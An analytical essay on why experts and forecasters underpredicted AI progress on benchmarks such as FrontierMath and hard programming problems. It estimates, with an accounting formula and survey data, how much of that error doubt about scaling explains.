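| FrontierMath score, 2030 | Median expert | 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | Median member of the public | 2025 | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd | 2025 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
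| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Median expert | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | Median expert | August–September 2025 | 10% | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI's help in November 2026 |

Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030, and models passed that level more than three years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points out that a model had nearly reached the end-of-2026 forecast for software tasks before the survey closed.

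Scores on small tests can exaggerate such surprises. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report on hard programming problems noted that GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it had solved five of 15 problems. Four earlier models had together solved three, so the number of problems solved by any model had risen by only two.

Todd is the most informative case because he was more optimistic about AI than most people. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would continue through 2028: larger-scale training on text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have continued so far, but his forecast for FrontierMath was still far too low.

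Todd gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he did not know whether the faster trend would last, he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it will reach 32% after two years. Someone who saw it rise from 2% to 4% and expected another two points every six months would predict only 10%. A score can't keep doubling as it approaches 100%, but the mistake matters most on hard new benchmarks, where scores start low. Someone completely confident in scaling could make both of Todd's mistakes.

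Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, slightly less than the panel's median expert. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He doubted this one ability, but expected the main sources of progress to continue. He also reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

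Not everyone who expected fast progress underestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, most of whom expected powerful AI soon. Their median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But their forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer hacking, and 12.6 points too low on simple computer tasks. Todd's own revenue forecast may turn out too high. He expected leading AI companies to have annualized revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, while superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies had passed $90 billion by July.

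Believing in scaling therefore seems to help forecasters, though comparing the groups doesn't show how much. Company leaders had the most confidence in scaling, but they also knew about unreleased models and had a financial reason to sound optimistic. Todd also scored himself and chose which forecasts to discuss.

### What LEAP panelists said about current methods

The best evidence for the doubt explanation comes from the panel's reasons for its Millennium Prize forecasts, because the same people gave both a forecast and a view of current methods. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that most people who gave high probabilities thought incremental improvements to language models would be enough, especially with tools such as proof checkers. People who gave low probabilities frequently argued that the current approach could not succeed, and some called for entirely new architectures, including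 systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

LEAP does not report how many panelists gave each reason, so we can't calculate a correlation. Panelists with low forecasts also gave reasons that did not depend on the method. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which led many panelists to treat 2027 and 2030 as almost impossible. Panelists also disagreed about how much help from AI would count as substantial.

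The experts, superforecasters and public gave broadly similar probabilities on this question, even though the public presumably knew much less about the limits of language models than computer scientists did. This suggests that forecasters probably did not need technical doubts to make a low forecast.

A later survey could provide better evidence. In April and May 2026, FRI asked panelists when they expected AGI and what would enable or block it by 2040. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this around 2050 if it happened. FRI could compare each person's answers to see whether those who named the limits of current methods as an obstacle gave later dates, but its published highlights don't include this comparison.

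Other LEAP questions measure what panelists expected people to think in 2030, which can be mistaken for the panelists' own doubt. Panelists predicted what share of the experts would agree in 2030 that AI still had various serious cognitive limitations. Murphy and colleagues also wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress, but the question was about how panelists would describe the situation in 2030. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* was reworded to describe the 23% as the expected share of panelists who would choose "rapid".

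### Did generalists borrow the doubt from experts?

Doubt could still be the main cause, because generalists may not be independent of experts. They read what experts write, so if many experts doubt scaling, generalists may forecast slow progress out of deference. Some of the tournament's written reasons support this. One team cited "many experts" who thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and another cited experts who saw limits in deep learning that scaling could not remove.

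But deference could also lead to earlier dates. A team that mentioned the doubting experts also suggested deferring somewhat to Cotra and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected powerful AI relatively soon. Another team thought AI experts had a record of "extreme optimism" and advised readers not to trust them too much. If superforecasters had copied the AI specialists, their median date for advanced AI would have been close to 2046 instead of 2060. The superforecasters' estimates converged during the tournament, while the AI specialists' estimates spread further apart.

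The forecasts for MATH are even harder to explain by deference. Anyone following Hendrycks and colleagues' extrapolation would have expected scores to stay near 10% for years unless methods improved. The Hypermind forecasters predicted 52% by 2025, which was far more optimistic but still much too low. In the later tournament, one participant cited Steinhardt's results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts between the first and last stages, so contact with expert evidence seems to have made them less pessimistic, at least in this case.

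Doubt picked up from experts could still have affected the more distant forecasts somewhat. FRI recorded the tournament forecasts at each stage, so it could check whether superforecasters moved their dates later after meeting experts who doubted scaling, and earlier after meeting experts who believed in it. A more convincing test would be an experiment in which researchers show every forecaster the same history of a benchmark, then show half of them, chosen at random, a survey in which most experts say that scaling will not be enough. If that half gave later dates, the difference would measure how much experts' doubt can push back the dates predicted by people who have no theory of their own.

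## How much of the underprediction can doubt about scaling explain?

The share of the underprediction that doubt about scaling can explain varies by target. On one test of hard programming problems, doubt might explain 10% to 23% of the amount by which experts underestimated AI. In mathematics, the same method gives estimates ranging from none of the error to all of it, depending on the question. The other targets don't allow an estimate, either because there is no usable comparison, because experts didn't underpredict, or because the outcome isn't known yet.

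### The accounting formula

Let w be the share of forecasters who doubt scaling, d their average error in years, and b the average error of everyone else. An error is positive if the forecast was too late. The average error of the whole group is

T = wd + (1 − w)b

If the doubters had made the same average error as everyone else, the total would have been b. The part of the error tied to doubt is therefore

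T − b = w(d − b)

Here are two invented cases, in both of which 80% of forecasters are doubters and their forecasts are 12 years too late:

| | Others 8 years too late | Others 2 years too late |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the whole group | 11.2 years | 10 years |
| Part tied to doubt | 3.2 years | 8 years |
| Share of the error tied to doubt | 29% | 80% |

The share of doubters, w, does not by itself determine how much of the error is tied to doubt, which also depends heavily on how wrong the others were. In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, the share of doubters ranged from 33% to 83%, depending on the question. Lowering w from 83% to 33% reduces the share of the error tied to doubt from 29% to 14% if the others' forecasts were eight years late, and from 81% to 62% if they were two years late.

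Dividing the part tied to doubt by the total gives a simpler formula:

share of the error tied to doubt = 1 − b/T

We can therefore answer the question by knowing how wrong the whole field was and how wrong the people who didn't doubt scaling were, without counting the doubters or knowing their average error.

The share can be below 0% or above 100%. If the others' forecasts were too early, b is negative and the share is above 100%, because their error partly cancelled the doubters' error. If the others' forecasts were even later than the doubters', the share is negative. Doubters may also give late dates for other reasons, so the share tied to doubt isn't necessarily caused by it.

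### Why a correlation is not enough

If a survey found a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between doubting scaling and giving late dates, doubt would account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in ranks. That percentage would not measure doubt's share of the underprediction, because the correlation describes differences between forecasters, while underprediction is an error in their average. If every forecaster added 20 years to their date, the correlation would stay the same but the average error would grow by 20 years. And if all of them doubted scaling equally, there would be no correlation, even if doubt had caused the entire error.

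We can convert a correlation into years if we know how spread out the forecasts are. Suppose each person is either a doubter or not, and r is the ordinary correlation (not the rank correlation) between being a doubter and the forecast date. Then

w(d − b) = r × s × √(w / (1 − w))

where s is the standard deviation of the forecast dates. If w is 0.8, the square root is 2, so a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 10 years give 6 years. That is 60% of the underprediction if the average error is 10 years, but only 20% if it is 30 years. In both cases doubt accounts for 9% of the variation between people.

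The result also depends on what kind of average we use. Here are five invented forecasts for something that happened in 2026:

| Forecaster | Doubts scaling? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | 2030 |
| B | No | 2035 |
| C | No | 2035 |
| D | Yes | 2040 |
| E | Yes | 2090 |

The mean forecast is 2046, which is 20 years too late. Without D and E it would be about 2033, so doubt about scaling accounts for nearly 13 of the 20 years. But the median is 2035 with or without them, so doubt accounts for none of the median's nine-year error.

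Some researchers do hold views like E's. In an interview quoted by the blog Planned Obsolescence, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recalled thinking it would be "hundreds of years" before anything remotely like a human mind existed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years and a mean of 1,310. For full automation of labour (FAOL), the median was 70 years and the mean about 784,000. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, so about three such answers among some 390 people would be enough to produce that mean.

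AI Impacts avoids this problem by averaging probabilities instead of years. The accounting formula is exact for the average probability in any year, because that average is w times the doubters' average plus (1 − w) times the others'. The formula is not exact for the published 50% date.

Adamczewski also found that many people put the probability of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 near zero, while many others put it near 100%. Nobody asked them about scaling, so these two groups may not be the people who doubt scaling and the people who believe in it. Answers about HLMI, which is nearly the same event, were less sharply divided, so the wording of the FAOL question may have produced much of the division.

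### Estimates for each type of target

To use the formula, we need forecasts from people who didn't doubt scaling, on the same questions the wider field answered. The closest match is Todd, who expected scaling and the other main sources of progress to continue and joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In the table, the panel's median expert represents the field, and Todd represents people without the doubt.

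| Target | Field's underprediction | Share tied to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Language, speech and code milestones from 2016 | 3 of 13 milestones by early 2023 | No range possible |
| Hard programming problems, 2026 | 39 to 86 percentage points | 10% to 23% |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 19 to 25 percentage points | 88% to 116% |
| Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | 90 percentage points | About −3% |
| Physical tasks from 2016 | None by early 2023 | Nothing to explain |
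| HLMI | Unknown | No range possible |

**Language and code.** AI reached about three more of the 2016 milestones than the forecasts implied, but AI Impacts did not ask the forecasters about scaling, so we can't calculate b. The 2022 forecasting tournament covered two language tests, but it compared superforecasters with experts rather than people who doubted scaling with people who believed in it.

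The comparison is better for code. For 2026, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on a set of hard programming problems, and Todd predicted 23%. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Since it cannot fall or exceed 100%, the median expert's forecast will be between 39 and 86 points too low. The nine-point gap between the two forecasts is therefore between 10% and 23% of the median expert's error.

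Across all 32 of the 2016 milestones, the forecasts had little total error. Levermore counted only about one more success than they implied, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged them "just right" overall. If people who did not doubt scaling had expected just half a success more than the whole group did, doubt would account for half of the error.

**Mathematics.** The median expert expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath in 2030, and Todd expected 97%. The score had reached 94% by September 2026, so the median expert will be 19 to 25 points too low. The 22-point gap between the two forecasts is 88% to 116% of that error, but this is a misleading measure of how much doubt explains because scores can't go above 100%. Measured in time, Todd's forecast was also more than three years too late.

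The comparison gives the opposite result for the Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, while Todd gave it 7%. AI did achieve this, so their errors were 90 and 93 percentage points, and in this comparison doubt about scaling accounts for none of the field's error. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, might have been a better comparison than Todd. Todd writes that Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted AI's progress on such problems, which he did in July 2025, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

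The field's largest forecasting error, measured in years, may also be in mathematics. The December 2024 survey's median date for solving a famous open problem was about 2054, which is about 28 years too late if we count a solution that Todd dates to September 2026. If researchers who did not doubt scaling had forecast 2040, doubt would account for half of the error, but Todd does not give their forecast separately.

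Three of the 2016 milestones required a robot: folding laundry, assembling LEGO and running a 5 km race. The forecasts implied about 0.8 successes by early 2023, and Levermore judged that there were none, so the forecasts slightly overpredicted progress. If respondents who doubted scaling gave later dates for these tasks, their doubt made the average forecast more accurate.

No one can calculate the error in a forecast date for HLMI until HLMI arrives or the date passes. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 will have been 12 years too late if HLMI arrives in 2035, or 13 years too early if it arrives in 2060. The 13-year shift in the aggregate date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys was a change of opinion, and treating it as an error in the 2022 forecast assumes that the 2023 forecast is right. The same applies to the 2024 survey, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes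 as "sooner than we thought".

The numerical estimates in the table rest on several assumptions:

- Doubters would have forecast like Todd if they had lost their doubt, even though he may differ from them in other ways.
- Todd had no relevant doubts of his own. This is doubtful for the Millennium Prize problem, because he thought AI might struggle to have new ideas.
- Todd's forecasts are typical of people who believe in scaling.
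- The median expert is a good substitute for the average expert.

Choosing more optimistic believers would raise the estimates. *AI 2027*, for example, is a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Todd cites its creators' assessment that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario. If we used its creators to represent everyone without the doubt, b would be slightly negative and doubt would account for slightly more than 100% of the error. But the scenario shows the path they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Also, if we choose believers because they made fast forecasts, the people we call doubters are bound to have made slower ones.

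### Other causes, and how they overlap with doubt

Many forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend on computing power. According to Planned Obsolescence, both superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. The 2023 post forecast that the cost would pass $1 billion by 2025. One reader noted that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion.

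Doubt about scaling can lead someone to forecast too little spending, because a person who thinks larger models will disappoint should expect companies to stop paying for them. In that case, the spending error counts as part of the underprediction explained by doubt. But someone who believes in scaling can make the same error because they think no company could afford it, and that error should be counted separately.

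The effect of better algorithms overlaps with the effect of doubt about scaling in a different way. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" argued that scale alone would not be enough. This was largely right, but better methods arrived within about a year. A forecaster who agreed with the paper and expected a long wait would have made two judgements, one about scaling and one about how quickly researchers would find new methods. Only the second was badly wrong, yet the accounting formula would attribute the whole difference between this person's forecast and a believer's to doubt about scaling.

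When several causes multiply each other's effects, there may be no unique way to divide a forecast's error between them. Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times as much effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. A forecaster expects spending and algorithmic efficiency each to double every year, so effective computation grows fourfold a year and the capability arrives after 5.0 years. In fact both triple every year, and it arrives after 3.1 years. Correcting either growth rate alone removes 61% of the error. The two shares add up to more than 100% because faster growth in one leaves less time for faster growth in the other to bring the date forward.

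General caution about change is another possible cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse overall than a simple rule that extended the current trend, though they were too optimistic about green technology. Caution that everyone shares raises b and d by the same amount. Caution that is more common among people who doubt scaling would widen the gap between b and d, and the formula would wrongly attribute the increase to doubt.

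The wording of a question can change the estimate in the same way, without changing anyone's view of scaling. Adamczewski found that when the 2023 AI Impacts survey asked for probabilities by fixed years, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines would be able to replace shop assistants by 2043. When it asked for the years matching fixed probabilities, about 85% of answers put the 50% chance earlier than that. Suppose a wording added 17 years to everyone's forecast, the gap between the two wordings for HLMI. In the invented case where doubters were 12 years late and the others two, the average error would rise from 10 years to 27. The part tied to doubt would still be eight years, but its share of the error would fall from 80% to 30%.
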